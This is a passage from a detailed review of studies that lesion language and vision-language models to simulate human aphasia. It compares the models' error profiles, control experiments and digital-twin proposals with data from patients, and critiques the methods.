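| Model, 25 steps | 71% | 4% | 5% | 1% | 1% | 18% |

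Martin and Dell chose these values by hand, so the fit shows only that the model can behave like this. Another patient, whose naming got worse with delay, allowed a real prediction. A faster decay rate reproduced the decline in naming. With the same settings, the model predicted that the patient would repeat 94% of words correctly after one second and 65% after five. The actual figures were 87% and 58%, the same drop of 29 percentage points. The model could have failed this test, although it covered only one patient and 45 words.

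### Searching 200,000 damaged models

In their July 2026 study, Yang and colleagues looked for lesions in LLaVA 1.6 that reproduce the naming errors of individual patients. The 278 patients with complete results on the Philadelphia Naming Test named 83 of the 175 pictures correctly on average, with scores ranging from 0 to 175. The researchers searched the 200,000 damaged models described earlier, which cover 4,000 combinations of layer, extent and noise level, each with 50 random draws of units and noise.

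Speech-language experts had classified the patients' answers, and a neural network classified the model's. The network agreed with expert labels on 89% of 3,160 answers. The team also reports using 3,160 answers to train the network, so the 89% may be optimistic because the network may have been tested on its training data. Two older programs with fixed rules agreed with the experts less often, at 66% and 73%, and recognised none of the 365 answers that experts labelled as no response.

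A patient who takes the test twice won't make exactly the same errors, so a model shouldn't have to match a patient more closely than the patient's own two results match each other. Yang and colleagues used data from 156 people who had taken the test twice to calculate the standard deviation of the count in each category. They then allowed the model's count to differ from the patient's by up to two standard deviations.

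The idea is sound, but the margins are wide, at about 16 answers for correct names and 23 for neologisms. The average patient produced 14 neologisms, so a damaged model that never produces one would still match that patient on neologisms. The margins are also the same for every patient, although someone who names nearly every picture has less room to vary than someone who names half of them.

For each patient, the researchers chose the damaged model that matched the patient in the most categories. The seven categories were correct answers and six types of error.

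| | At least six categories | All seven categories |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the 50 random draws | 272 patients (97.8%) | 221 patients (79.5%) |
| Median of the 50 draws at the same settings | 155 patients (55.8%) | 104 patients (37.4%) |

Every patient matched in at least four categories. These results are stronger than those in the 2025 poster by Desai and colleagues, which reported a match in all eight categories for 37% of 81 patients. (The poster counted nonwords that resemble the target separately from other neologisms.) Formal errors matched least often in the poster too, in about 70% of cases, while every other category matched in more than 95%.

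Both searches use far more information than the exact matches Fridriksson and colleagues reported in February, which relied on counts from only ten items.

### How much does the search explain?

Yang and colleagues also report how often smaller searches succeed, which shows how much the headline figure depends on the size of the search.

| Damaged models tried for each patient | Patients matched in at least six categories |
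|---|---|
| 1, chosen at random | 13.4% |
| 5, chosen at random | 34.9% |
| 4,000 (every setting, one random draw each) | 90.9% on average |
| 200,000 (every setting, 50 random draws each) | 97.8% |

The study reports a p-value of 1.5 × 10⁻⁸⁸ for the difference between the first and last rows. This comparison shows that the best of 200,000 attempts beats a single attempt, which would be true of almost any collection of varied profiles.

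A fair comparison would run the same search on artificial profiles unrelated to language, but the team did this only for searches of five. Five damaged models included one that matched in at least six categories for 34.9% of patients, compared with 25.8% for five artificial profiles. When only five categories had to match, the artificial profiles did slightly better, at 63.4% against 62.7%. The damaged models therefore have a modest advantage, and it is unknown whether it would hold in a search of 200,000. If both kinds of profile matched nearly everyone in a search that large, the 97.8% match rate would be little evidence that the damaged models resemble patients.

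The source of the advantage is also unclear, because the paper describes the artificial profiles in two incompatible ways. According to the main text, the researchers drew the count for each category independently, which would destroy any relationship between categories. According to the supplement, they drew the counts from a distribution that preserves the correlations. Yang and colleagues conclude that the real models do better because they combine errors in the way patients do. This follows only if the counts were drawn independently, and even then some of the advantage could arise because seven independent counts needn't add up to 175. Unless the researchers corrected for this, an artificial patient could name 150 pictures correctly and fail to respond to another 100.

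The median results are a better guide to the effect of the settings. At the chosen layer, extent and noise level, a typical random draw matched 55.8% of patients in at least six categories, compared with 34.9% for the best of five random models. However, the researchers still chose the settings after seeing how well they fitted.

The gap between 55.8% and 97.8% may simply be due to the luck of 50 draws. Yang and colleagues attribute it to the choice of particular units within a layer, which they think allows more precise modelling of individuals. But when they restricted the damage in a control experiment to the units that responded most during picture naming, the share of patients matched barely changed, from 59.4% to 58.3%. That makes their explanation doubtful, because it suggests that it hardly matters whether the damaged units are the ones most involved in naming.

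### Matching a patient without the main symptom

The model has to match only six of the seven categories, so for many patients it can miss the most important one. About a quarter of the patients (roughly 68) made mainly formal errors, which are real words that only sound like the target. These patients made 67 formal errors on average, while the damaged model, which has no step for assembling words from sounds, made about 15 at its most susceptible layer.

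Even so, only four of these patients are among the six whom the search failed to match in six categories. Those four made 113 formal errors on average. The others could pass because the margins are wide enough for other responses to make up for the missing formal errors. A damaged model that makes 39 too few formal errors can make 16 too many correct responses and 23 too many neologisms and still match in every category except formal errors. A patient whose main symptom is saying "mat" for "cat" can therefore have a "high-quality" match in a model that rarely makes such errors.

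The shortage looked worse when Yang and colleagues rescored about 37 million of the model's answers with stricter checks on whether each was a real word and whether it sounded like the target. Formal errors fell from 2.1% of answers to 1.3%. Nonwords with some resemblance to the target were more common, at about 8%, but only about a third of these kept at least half of the target's sounds. The rest were mostly garbled or cut-off versions of related words that happened to share a sound with the target.

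The mixed errors have a similar problem. Of those that passed the sound check, 99.6% resembled the correct word in sound only by sharing its first or last sound. Dell's model predicts that words related in both meaning and sound will appear more often than chance, because sounds influence which word is chosen. Many pairs of related words share a first or last sound by accident, so LLaVA could produce mixed errors without any such influence. To test for it, the researchers would need to compare the number of mixed errors LLaVA made with the number expected by chance.

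### Three settings and two weights

Yang and colleagues emphasise that they need only three parameters to reproduce a patient's errors, compared with Dell's two, but they also choose among 50 random draws. Each draw determines which units are damaged and what happens to as many as 320 million weights. Dell's program also uses random noise, but it averages over many simulated attempts to name a picture instead of picking the attempt that best fits a patient.

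The larger difference is that a patient's value of p leads to a prediction a clinician can check. A patient with a low p should have trouble repeating words. Finding that damage to layer 27 reproduces a patient's errors doesn't lead to a prediction of this kind.

Damage to different layers can reproduce the same patient's errors. For six example patients, the team compared the settings that gave the best single match with those that gave the best median match, and the settings differed for all six. For one patient, the best single match came from layer 34, with noise in 30% of the units, and the best median match came from layer 10, with weaker noise in 10%. Both settings reproduced the patient's errors within the margins.

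One patient can match damage in layers as far apart as 10 and 34. This is a problem for the reverse mapping that Fridriksson and colleagues proposed, which depends on patients with different deficits matching damage in different layers. The July search assigns a layer to every patient, which is the first step in testing this, but Yang and colleagues don't report whether the layer varies with the type of deficit. The clearest pattern they report is that more severely impaired patients match heavier damage. Even if the layer did vary with the type of deficit, that would be hard to interpret as long as one patient can match such distant layers.

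LLaVA has one big advantage over Dell's model. Dell's six-word network doesn't take pictures as input, and its builders chose the words so that random output would give roughly the same mix of errors as random English sounds. LLaVA names the actual test drawings and has a vocabulary of thousands of words that weren't chosen to model aphasia. It can therefore predict things that Dell's network can't, such as which pictures a patient will get wrong, but matching only the error totals ignores that information.

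A simple check would be to choose a patient's lesion using half of the pictures and test it on the other half. The researchers could also choose a lesion from a patient's naming errors and see whether it predicts the same patient's errors on the sentence test, much as Dell's group did with repetition. The laboratory already has answers from both tests for some patients.

### Digital twins

Both South Carolina papers present these matches as a step towards digital twins for testing treatments. Fridriksson and colleagues suggest simulating thousands of virtual patients to learn who benefits from a therapy, and imitating dementia by gradually increasing the damage. Yang and colleagues declare no competing interests, although two of them, Fridriksson and Newman-Norlund, list ALLT.AI among their affiliations.

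Nobody has yet tried therapy on one of these twins. The damaged versions of LLaVA reproduce a patient's errors at one moment, and their weights stay fixed afterwards, but a twin for therapy has to be able to learn. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that matching errors doesn't show that a model would respond to therapy as the patient would, or that the match would last as the patient changes.

Researchers have long used smaller networks to study rehabilitation after brain damage. In *Relearning after Damage in Connectionist Networks*, Plaut (1996) modeled rehabilitation by retraining networks after damage. An earlier conference version with the same title describes a damaged network that had learned to derive the meanings of words from their spelling. The location of the damage strongly affected how much the network recovered with retraining and how far the recovery spread to words that were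 not retrained.

In a second simulation, retraining on words that are unusual for their category helped untrained words more than retraining on typical ones did. This surprising result suggests that therapists teaching bird names should have patients practise "penguin" before "robin". The effect probably arises because unusual members show the range of features in a category, while typical members mostly repeat the features they share. In 2003 Swathi Kiran and Cynthia Thompson reported a similar pattern in a small number of people with aphasia, for whom practising unusual words also helped with typical ones. Welbourne and Lambon Ralph later retrained a damaged reading network to predict which therapies would work better for people with acquired dyslexia, a loss of reading ability. More recently, another group partly restored language in a damaged mixture-of-experts model by retraining it.

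Kiran, now at Boston University, has taken the idea furthest with BiLex, a twin for people who speak both Spanish and English. *An Introduction to Machine Learning for Speech-Language Pathologists* explains how it works. BiLex has one map of meanings, shared by both languages, and a separate map of word sounds for each language. To reflect the patient's language history, training strengthens the links between the maps according to how much the person reports having used each language. The developers first checked BiLex against the results of 13 patients who had already had therapy.

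Boston University's *BU Researchers Use “Digital Twins” to Predict Language Recovery After Stroke* describes the next step, a randomised trial with 48 bilingual stroke survivors. Before therapy began, BiLex simulated how each person would recover if treated in English and if treated in Spanish. Under the design set out in *Telerehabilitation for Word Retrieval Deficits in Bilinguals With Aphasia*, half the patients received therapy in the language with the better simulated recovery and half in the other language, with the same kind of treatment for both groups. If BiLex cannot predict which language is better for a patient's therapy, the two groups should recover equally well on average.

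Other digital twins don't simulate language. *Digital Twin Model of Treatment Outcomes in Post-Stroke Aphasia* predicts naming performance during therapy from brain scans, demographic details and health records, and accounts for more than half of the variance. It also tests how the prediction changes when a virtual patient's blood pressure, diabetes or weight is altered. Such a model could be useful in a clinic, but it can't suggest which words to practise. Accurate predictions of people's scores may also depend heavily on how well they could name pictures before therapy, so predicting how much they improve is a harder test.

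Validating a LLaVA twin would combine these approaches. Before therapy, researchers would fit the damaged model to a patient's errors, retrain it on the words the patient will practise, and record its predictions for both practised and unpractised words. The twin would have to predict the patient's later improvement better than initial severity alone does. If it did, a trial like Kiran's could test whether treatment guided by the twin helps.

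During retraining, a large model might relearn a list of words within a few rounds by adjusting its undamaged layers, which would not help a therapist estimate how many sessions a patient needs. The researchers would have to choose the amount of retraining using data from one group of patients and then test it on another.

Several lesions can fit the same patient, which would also complicate predictions of recovery. Plaut's network recovered differently depending on where it was damaged. If the same is true of LLaVA, a lesion in layer 10 and one in layer 34 could match a patient's errors equally well but predict different recoveries. Retraining the model after each lesion would show whether they do, without new patients.

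## Damaging components chosen for their role in language

The South Carolina team added noise to whole layers without first determining what those layers did. Other researchers look for the parts of a model that matter for language and damage only those. If they have found the right parts, even slight damage should do a lot of harm, and more to language than to other abilities. The usual control is to damage the same number of randomly chosen parts, because removing any hundred parts of a network might make it worse.

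### Units that respond to sentences

Neuroscientists can find a person's language network by scanning their brain while they read sentences and strings of nonwords such as "LUT REE UMLY LOND", then identifying the areas that respond more to the sentences. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied the same comparison to language models in *The LLM Language Network*.

The researchers, at EPFL in Switzerland and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave ten open models 240 sentences and 240 strings of nonwords from the brain studies. They recorded the activity of every unit at the output of every layer. As before, a unit is one position in the list of numbers that represents a token, but here the same position in two layers counts as two units. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 4,096 positions each, so it has 131,072 units.

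For each unit, they calculated a t-statistic:

t = (average activity for sentences − average activity for nonwords) ÷ standard error of the difference

A hypothetical unit that averages 2.0 for sentences and 1.5 for nonwords, with a standard error of 0.05, has a t of 10. If its activity varied more, raising the standard error to 0.25, t would be 2. The units with the highest t made up the model's "language network". The researchers silenced between 0.125% and 1% of all units, starting with those with the highest t. As a control, they silenced the same number of units drawn at random from the rest and averaged the results of three draws.

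They tested the models on two grammar benchmarks, SyntaxGym and BLiMP, and on GLUE, which tests broader understanding. The table shows average scores across the three benchmarks for five of the models and for all ten together.

| Model | Intact | 1% of units silenced, language-selective | 1% of units silenced, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 71.0 | 58.0 | 68.8 |
| Gemma-2B | 69.7 | 38.2 | 60.3 |
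| Llama-2-13B | 75.8 | 36.9 | 72.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 55.9 | 76.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 76.0 | 45.1 | 74.9 |
| Mean of all ten models | 73.3 | 44.8 | 70.9 |

Silencing the language-selective units lowered the models' scores by 28.5 points on average, compared with 2.4 points for random units. In Gemma-2B, silencing just 46 units lowered the score from 69.7 to 45.4. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost less than two points when the researchers silenced the same fraction of its units.

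This result could easily have come out differently, because the researchers chose the units by their activity, not by their effect on test scores. They used the same approach to look for units that handle demanding reasoning and units that handle other people's beliefs. Silencing the units chosen for reasoning did distinctly more harm than silencing random ones in only three of ten models, and silencing those chosen for beliefs did so in only four.

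One of the failures shows why the random control matters. Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct answered 51% of questions about false beliefs correctly. Its score fell to 18% after the researchers silenced the 1% of units that seemed most involved in reasoning about beliefs, but silencing random units lowered it just as much. Without the control, the first drop would have looked like strong evidence for a specialised network.

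### Whether the units form a language network

The contrast between sentences and nonwords is broad, so it could pick out units that have little to do with language as such. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), a paper on the separation between grammar and other abilities, raises this objection. It argues that the EPFL method may have found outliers, which are units with unusually large values that much of the later computation depends on. Setting such a unit to zero gives the following layers numbers unlike any they received in training, so the model may fail at everything.

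The EPFL results for Gemma-2B may show this. Silencing a random 1% of its units lowered its score by more than nine points, while the other nine models each lost less than three. Silencing 0.5% lowered Gemma-2B's score by less than one point. Perhaps one of the three random draws included a few outliers.

However, the chosen units responded less to arithmetic, computer code and random characters than to sentences, much as the human language areas do. The selection procedure didn't guarantee this, since it used only sentences and nonwords. The units may therefore respond fairly specifically to language, even if silencing them harms more than language.

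A stricter control would match the random units to the chosen ones in typical activity and in layer. The language-selective units tended to cluster in certain layers, while the random ones came from the whole model. The South Carolina experiments showed that the harm from damage depends on the layer, so location alone could explain some of the difference.

*On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) identifies 5,228 neurons associated with grammatical categories such as noun and verb, about 1.1% of the neurons in a 32-layer model. Disabling them changed the grammatical category of the predicted next word 41.2% of the time, compared with 3.6% when the same number of random neurons were disabled in each layer. However, a change of category isn't necessarily an error. After "the sheep", for example, a verb and an adverb can both be correct.

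It is also hard to show that the damage spares other abilities. People with severe aphasia can often still do arithmetic or work out what someone else believes. AlKhamissi and colleagues write in the paper that this separation is not evident in language models, because a model that can't understand sentences can't do any task that comes in words. With its language-selective units silenced, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". In EPFL's less cautious account of the work, AlKhamissi compares silencing these units to a stroke that severely impairs language and leaves everything else intact.

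To get around this problem, AlKhamissi suggests silencing the language units of a model that also accepts images and testing whether the model can still identify objects or solve visual problems. If it could, the comparison with a stroke would be much stronger.

Even then, the EPFL experiments would reveal little about aphasia. In each BLiMP item, the model must give the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one, so guessing scores 50%. With 1% of their units silenced, Gemma-7B scored 49% and Llama-2-13B scored 51%. Such scores show that a model has lost an ability, but not what kinds of errors it would make.

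Later work used the method for narrower questions. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) replaces the sentences and nonwords with grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and selects the 1% of units whose activity differs most between them. Different kinds of agreement, such as subject-verb agreement, involved the same units.

### A model made of experts

Some models are already divided into parts that a researcher can damage. In an ordinary language model, every token passes through all the weights in each layer. A mixture-of-experts model replaces one large block of each layer with many smaller blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router. The router scores the experts for each token and sends the token only to those with the highest scores. The layer then combines their outputs. This reduces the computation needed for each token, since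 most of the model's weights go unused.

OLMoE, an open model of this type, has 1,024 experts, with 64 in each of its 16 layers. Its router picks eight experts per layer for each token, so about a billion of the model's roughly seven billion weights are active at once. Developers don't assign the experts specialities, but during training they can come to handle different kinds of words or constructions, which is why some researchers compare them to brain regions.

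### Imitating Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia

In *Bridging Brains and Models* (August 2025), Wang, Sun and colleagues tried to give OLMoE two classic forms of aphasia. People with Broca's aphasia speak with effort, in short phrases that lack many grammatical words, but understand speech fairly well. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently, but much of what they say makes no sense. The researchers treated Broca's aphasia as a loss of grammar and Wernicke's as a loss of meaning.

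The researchers damaged one expert at a time, tested the model, and restored the expert before damaging the next. They measured grammar with 26,000 sentence pairs from BLiMP. To measure meaning, they had the model judge how similar the two sentences in each of 17,824 pairs were, and correlated its judgements with people's.

To damage an expert, they overwrote its weights with random numbers between −a and a, where

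a = √(6 ÷ (number of inputs + number of outputs))

For a block with 2,048 inputs and 1,024 outputs, a is about 0.044. This method erases what the expert learned but keeps its output at a normal size, whereas the heaviest South Carolina noise makes the damaged weights much larger. Wang and colleagues argue that zeroing the weights would be less realistic because damaged brain regions often remain active without working properly. The tissue at the centre of a stroke is dead, though their argument may hold for the tissue around it.

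Damaging a single expert lowered the grammar score in 1,020 of the 1,024 cases and the meaning score in 551, or 54%. Random changes in the meaning score would lower it in about half of the cases, so many of the 551 experts may have little to do with meaning. At least 547 of them also lowered the grammar score when damaged, since only four experts did not.

The researchers ranked the experts in each list by how much damaging each one lowered the score, then damaged more and more of them together, starting at the top. They left out four experts that were among the 15 most important for both tasks. Damaging the top 10% of the grammar list (about 100 experts) lowered accuracy from 75.4% to 57.4%, and with more than 30% damaged, accuracy was no better than guessing. Damaging the top 10% of the meaning list (about 55 experts) lowered the correlation with human judgements from 0.57 to 0.11.

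These losses are severe, but the study has no random control, and damaging any 100 of the 1,024 experts might have done much of the same harm. Wang and colleagues also don't report how the model with damaged grammar experts did on the meaning test, or how the model with damaged meaning experts did on the grammar test. Without those results, it's unclear whether the model had two different disorders or one general impairment measured in two ways.

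The researchers compared the model with patients using questions from AphasiaBank, a collection of recorded interviews. When asked how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, a patient with Broca's aphasia said "The the bread. Jams. Peanut butter." With its grammar experts damaged, the model produced the phrase "classic classic classic classic classic peanut butter and jelly sandwich". A patient with Wernicke's aphasia said "she gets breasted food", and the model produced the phrase "the process of a process" when its meaning experts were damaged.

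The second pair match reasonably well, because both are fluent but have almost no content. The first pair are less convincing, because the patient names the ingredients and leaves out most of the grammar that would connect them, while the model keeps "and" and gets stuck on an adjective. Wang and colleagues list several ways to measure the resemblance, including vocabulary and missing grammatical words, but report only examples.

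Dividing the syndromes into grammar and meaning also oversimplifies them. A model that produces text can't show effortful speech, one of the clearest signs of Broca's aphasia. People with damage further back in the brain often misuse grammatical words, so a good imitation of Wernicke's aphasia should probably contain grammatical errors too.

### Retraining the undamaged experts

Wang and colleagues then tested whether the rest of the model could take over, as healthy parts of a patient's brain may do during recovery. They froze the weights of the damaged experts and trained the undamaged ones on DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations. Scores improved more when they used more conversations.

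| | Intact | Damaged | After training on all the conversations | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar (accuracy) | 75.4% | 57.4% | 65.4% | 44% |
| Meaning (correlation with people's judgements) | 0.569 | 0.089 | 0.210 | 25% |

The paper's conclusion gives the recovery as over 40%, which is true for grammar but not for meaning. Ordinary conversation contains no instruction in judging sentence pairs, so some of the improvement must have come from relearning something more general about English.

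The researchers also retrained the damaged models on 70% of the test items and tested them on the other 30%. The grammar score rose to 98.9%, far above the undamaged model's 75.4%, and the meaning score rose to 0.619. Recovery alone wouldn't explain a grammar score above the undamaged model's, so the damaged models probably learned the test. BLiMP builds its sentences from templates, so the held-out items resemble those used for training. To separate recovery from practice, the researchers would have to give an undamaged copy of the model the same training and compare the two.

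### Components linked to patients' speech

The same eight researchers addressed some of these problems in January 2026, in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). They added a random-damage control, a clinical test and, for comparison, an ordinary model called OLMo. OLMo has no router or experts, and its components are groups of neurons within a layer.

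This time the researchers chose components by their link to the speech of real patients. They trained one copy of each model on 313 samples from people with Broca's aphasia and another on 63 samples from people with Wernicke's aphasia. At every step of training, they multiplied each weight by its gradient, which indicates how much a small change in the weight would change the model's error. They ignored the sign and added up the results:

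score of a component = sum over its weights and all training steps of |gradient × weight|

For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.02 adds 0.01 to its component's score at that step. A high score means the component mattered a lot while the model was learning to imitate the patients.

The researchers then damaged the highest-scoring 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% and 2% of components in the original models, mainly by the same random overwriting. In OLMoE, 2% is about 20 experts, far fewer than the 100 or so damaged in August. As a control, they damaged the same number of randomly chosen components.

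Wang and colleagues tested the damaged models with items from the Western Aphasia Battery, the source of the South Carolina team's sentence test. The battery yields an Aphasia Quotient, which combines scores for spontaneous speech, comprehension, repetition and naming on a scale from 0 to 100. A person who scores below 93.8 counts as having aphasia. Some items need pictures or a clinician, so they kept only the items that work as text and rescaled the scores.

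The undamaged models scored between 93.97 and 94.82, so even the best score was only about one point above the cut-off for a diagnosis. Falling below that cut-off therefore means very little, particularly because the cut-off was set for the full test, not a selection of its items.

Comparing targeted with random damage is more informative. The quotient fell steadily as the researchers damaged more components, and it fell further when they damaged components linked to aphasia than when they damaged random ones. The difference was largest when they damaged the most components, where models with random damage still did fairly well. The paper plots the damaged models' scores without giving exact figures, and it doesn't report how many random sets the researchers tried. With only 20 experts in a set, a single random set could happen to do unusually little or unusually great harm.

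The type of model also seemed to matter. In OLMo, damage to Broca-linked and Wernicke-linked components eventually lowered the quotient by similar amounts, but in OLMoE, damage to Wernicke-linked experts lowered it faster than damage to Broca-linked experts. Wang and colleagues see this as evidence that experts separate the two syndromes better than groups of neurons do.

However, the quotient measures how severe an aphasia is, and two syndromes can be equally severe. Clinicians tell them apart by the pattern of subtest scores. A person with Broca's aphasia has poor fluency and relatively good comprehension, and a person with Wernicke's aphasia has the reverse. The researchers had scores for all four subtests but report only the total. The subtest scores would have shown whether the Broca-type model lost its fluency and kept its comprehension.

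The paper's evidence about the type of disorder consists of replies to a single question, "How are you today?" OLMoE replied only "Yes" after damage to its Broca-linked experts, and OLMo replied "You are not an AI model." after damage to its Wernicke-linked components. The randomly damaged models gave normal, polite replies. These examples fit the Broca and Wernicke labels, but a one-word answer to a short question is weak evidence of a grammatical disorder.

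The researchers trained a small classifier on speech from 11 people with aphasia to label sentences as more typical of Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia. They used it to check the copies of the model that they had trained on patients' speech, and it assigned 80% to 95% of those copies' sentences to the intended syndrome. This shows that a model can learn to imitate the two kinds of speech. Running the classifier on the damaged models would have tested whether damage also produces them, but the researchers did not do this.

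### What the choice of components builds in

The August study is close to circular. Wang and colleagues picked the experts that lowered the grammar score when damaged, then damaged them all together and found that the score fell. They used the same sentences to choose the experts and to test the result. The score could have held steady if the other experts had made up for the loss, but a fall was by far the most likely outcome.

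The January study avoids this by using patients' speech to choose components and testing them on clinical questions. But a component can score highly without having any special link to aphasia. Some experts, such as the four that the researchers set aside in August, matter for nearly everything, and these would probably score highly no matter whose speech the model was learning to imitate. Damaging them would do more harm than damaging random experts, whatever the training text was.

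Training a third copy of the model on healthy speakers from the same archive would help separate these explanations. The researchers could damage the components that score highest for healthy speech and compare the results. If the quotient fell just as far, the link to aphasia would have contributed nothing to the drop. The August study already used interviews with healthy people, so suitable material exists.

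The reasoning behind the selection is also puzzling. A component that scores highly for Broca's aphasia helps the model produce halting speech, so one might expect removing it to make the model worse at sounding like a patient. A stroke, by contrast, destroys tissue that the person needed for normal speech. Wang and colleagues assume that the components that help produce halting speech are also needed for normal speech, which may be true but needs evidence.

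Results of this kind can also depend on how researchers measure importance. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) tested 17 models by finding the neurons that seemed most important for Chinese or for English and disabling them. Disabling the "Chinese" neurons hurt Chinese more than English in all 17 models, but in 12 of them, disabling the "English" neurons did not clearly hurt English more than Chinese. This asymmetry reversed under a different measure of importance, so it does not establish that models keep Chinese in a separate place and spread English throughout. The paper concludes that most models have some language-specific structure, but that the choice of measure affects which language appears to have it.

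The EPFL and mixture-of-experts studies used three different measures: a unit's response to sentences, the harm caused by damaging an expert, and a component's role in learning patients' speech. Applying all three to one model would show whether they select the same components. If they don't, at most one of them can be identifying *the* language system. Comparing them with a random control wouldn't show which one, since all three could easily do better than random selection.

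The South Carolina team damaged every layer in turn, so its choice of damage did not depend on assumptions about which layers handle language. Another way to avoid such assumptions is to zero each weight matrix in turn and see which symptoms appear.

### Whether the South Carolina study was the first

Researchers have damaged artificial networks to imitate patients since the 1990s, and several groups had done it with large language models before Fridriksson and colleagues posted their preprint on 3 February 2026. Fridriksson told Europa Press in November 2026 that the methods of clinical neurology can be applied to understanding AI, and that his paper was the first to do so. The claim to be first is wrong if taken broadly.

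AlKhamissi and colleagues posted the first version of their paper on 4 November 2024, fifteen months earlier. In February 2025, a preprint by Chengcheng Wang, Jixing Li of City University of Hong Kong and colleagues described simulations of aphasia in large language models. Wang and colleagues report that they damaged layers of multimodal models to cause specific deficits, a method very similar to the South Carolina team's way of damaging LLaVA. The first mixture-of-experts study followed in August.

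Earlier studies had also given clinical tests to damaged models. Wang and colleagues used the Western Aphasia Battery in January 2026, a few weeks before the South Carolina preprint. That is too short a time for one study to have inspired the other, so the two groups may well have worked independently. Desai and colleagues had used picture naming in their 2025 poster, although their group overlapped with Fridriksson's.

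Fridriksson's statement is easier to defend if "in this way" refers to the whole BLUM procedure. The EPFL group compared its models with brain scans, but the scans came from healthy people reading. The models' language-selective units predicted their brain activity better than random units did when the researchers used only a few, but this advantage had disappeared by the time they used 1% of the units. The two mixture-of-experts studies used patients' words and a clinical test, but no brain scans.

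The new step was to predict a brain lesion from a language model's errors and compare it with real patients' lesions. The other groups lacked the records to do this. This step is also the hardest part of the method to interpret, because invented error profiles might pass the same comparison.

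## A test of five models whose symptoms differed from patients'

In May 2026 Roll and colleagues damaged five small language models and found that their symptoms differed greatly from those of people with aphasia. They were re-examining two earlier papers that had reported imitating particular types of aphasia. Wang and colleagues had damaged components linked to patients' speech. Chengcheng Wang's group had written in *Emergent modularity in large language models* that the semantic deficits of Wernicke's aphasia were fairly easy to simulate, while the grammatical problems of Broca's aphasia were harder.

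Roll and colleagues object to comparing models with such labels because people with the same diagnosis differ widely. A model can fit the label "Broca's" and still be unlike most people with that diagnosis. Roll and colleagues compare individual symptoms instead.

### The Text Aphasia Battery

Clinical aphasia tests rely on pictures, speech and a clinician listening to the patient. In *The Text Aphasia Battery (TAB)*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2025) adapted one of these tests for models that only read and write. Their version has four parts with five items each.

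| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Connected text | "Describe a happy childhood memory." |
| Word comprehension | "Which object is used for cutting?" (six options) |
| Sentence comprehension | "Are witnesses questioned by police?" |
| Repetition | "catastrophe" |

The original battery scores the last three parts as right or wrong and checks only the connected text for symptoms. In the lesion study, the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, to label every answer for 21 symptoms, marking each as present or absent. The symptoms include anomia (trouble finding words), false starts ("a ca cat") and missing function words ("I going store").

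To check Gemini, five speech-language pathologists labelled 561 texts from patients and damaged models, and 82 of the texts had labels from more than one pathologist. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. With common symptoms given more weight, kappa was 0.286 between pathologists and 0.255 between Gemini and the pathologists' majority view. Gemini is therefore about as reliable as a clinician, but clinicians agree only weakly about these symptoms from a transcript alone.

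Averaging over thousands of answers removes random disagreement, but not a consistent tendency to label machine text differently from human speech. Other language models' labels for individual symptoms also differed from Gemini's, and Qwen's agreed with Gemini's barely more than chance would predict (0.026). Differences between broad groups of symptoms are more trustworthy than differences in any one symptom.

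### Seven matrices, one at a time

Each layer of these models has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which then processes each token separately. In "The sheep bleated because it was hungry", attention can bring information about "sheep" to the word "it". Seven matrices of weights perform most of the computation in each layer.

- The query matrix converts the current token's numbers into a list called a query.
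- The key matrix converts each earlier token's numbers into a key, and the better the key matches the query, the more that token counts.
- The value matrix determines what information an earlier token contributes.
- The output matrix converts the combined information into a form that the layer can add to the current token's numbers.
- The up matrix, in the feed-forward part, expands the token's numbers into a longer list.
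- The gate matrix produces a second list of the same length, which scales each entry of the first up or down.
- The down matrix compresses the result to the original length.

Roll and colleagues set a random 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the weights in one matrix to zero, tested the model and then restored the weights. They did this for every matrix in every layer of five models with about a billion parameters each: two versions of Llama 3.2, two of OLMo 2 and one of Gemma 3. The models have 90 layers in total, so this produced about 2,500 different lesions. The models always chose the most probable next token and generated up to 80 tokens per answer.

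This gave 112,426 scored answers, including repeats. For comparison, Gemini also labelled 6,000 transcribed passages from AphasiaBank, the archive of recorded interviews, with 1,000 for each of five types of aphasia and 1,000 from people without aphasia. The passages came from 30 collections, two of which bear Fridriksson's name, so a few of the patients may also be among South Carolina's.

### The same symptoms in different proportions

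Every symptom appeared in some answers from the damaged models, but the rates were very different from people's.

| Symptom | People | Damaged models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Anomia | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech ("stuff and things") | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Drifting off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |

The figures for people seem to include the passages from healthy speakers, so the rates for patients alone are probably higher. In a typical loop, a model that was supposed to describe a scene wrote "The boy is pushing the girl" again and again.

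Part of the gap could arise because people told stories, while many of the models' items needed only a one-word answer. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison using only connected text and added the undamaged models. The table gives the average rate of symptoms in each group. "Other" covers repetition loops, stock phrases and drifting off topic.

| Group of symptoms | Undamaged models | Damaged models | People's narratives |
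|---|---|---|---|
| Other | 32.3% | 33.4% | 14.2% |
| Semantic | 4.4% | 4.3% | 18.3% |
| Syntactic | 1.1% | 1.3% | 17.7% |
| Fluency | 0.0% | 1.3% | 15.0% |
| Phonological | 0.0% | 0.1% | 4.6% |

Damage barely changed the models' symptoms. On average, it raised no group of symptoms by more than 1.3 percentage points. Most of the difference between patients and the damaged models therefore also exists between patients and undamaged small language models.

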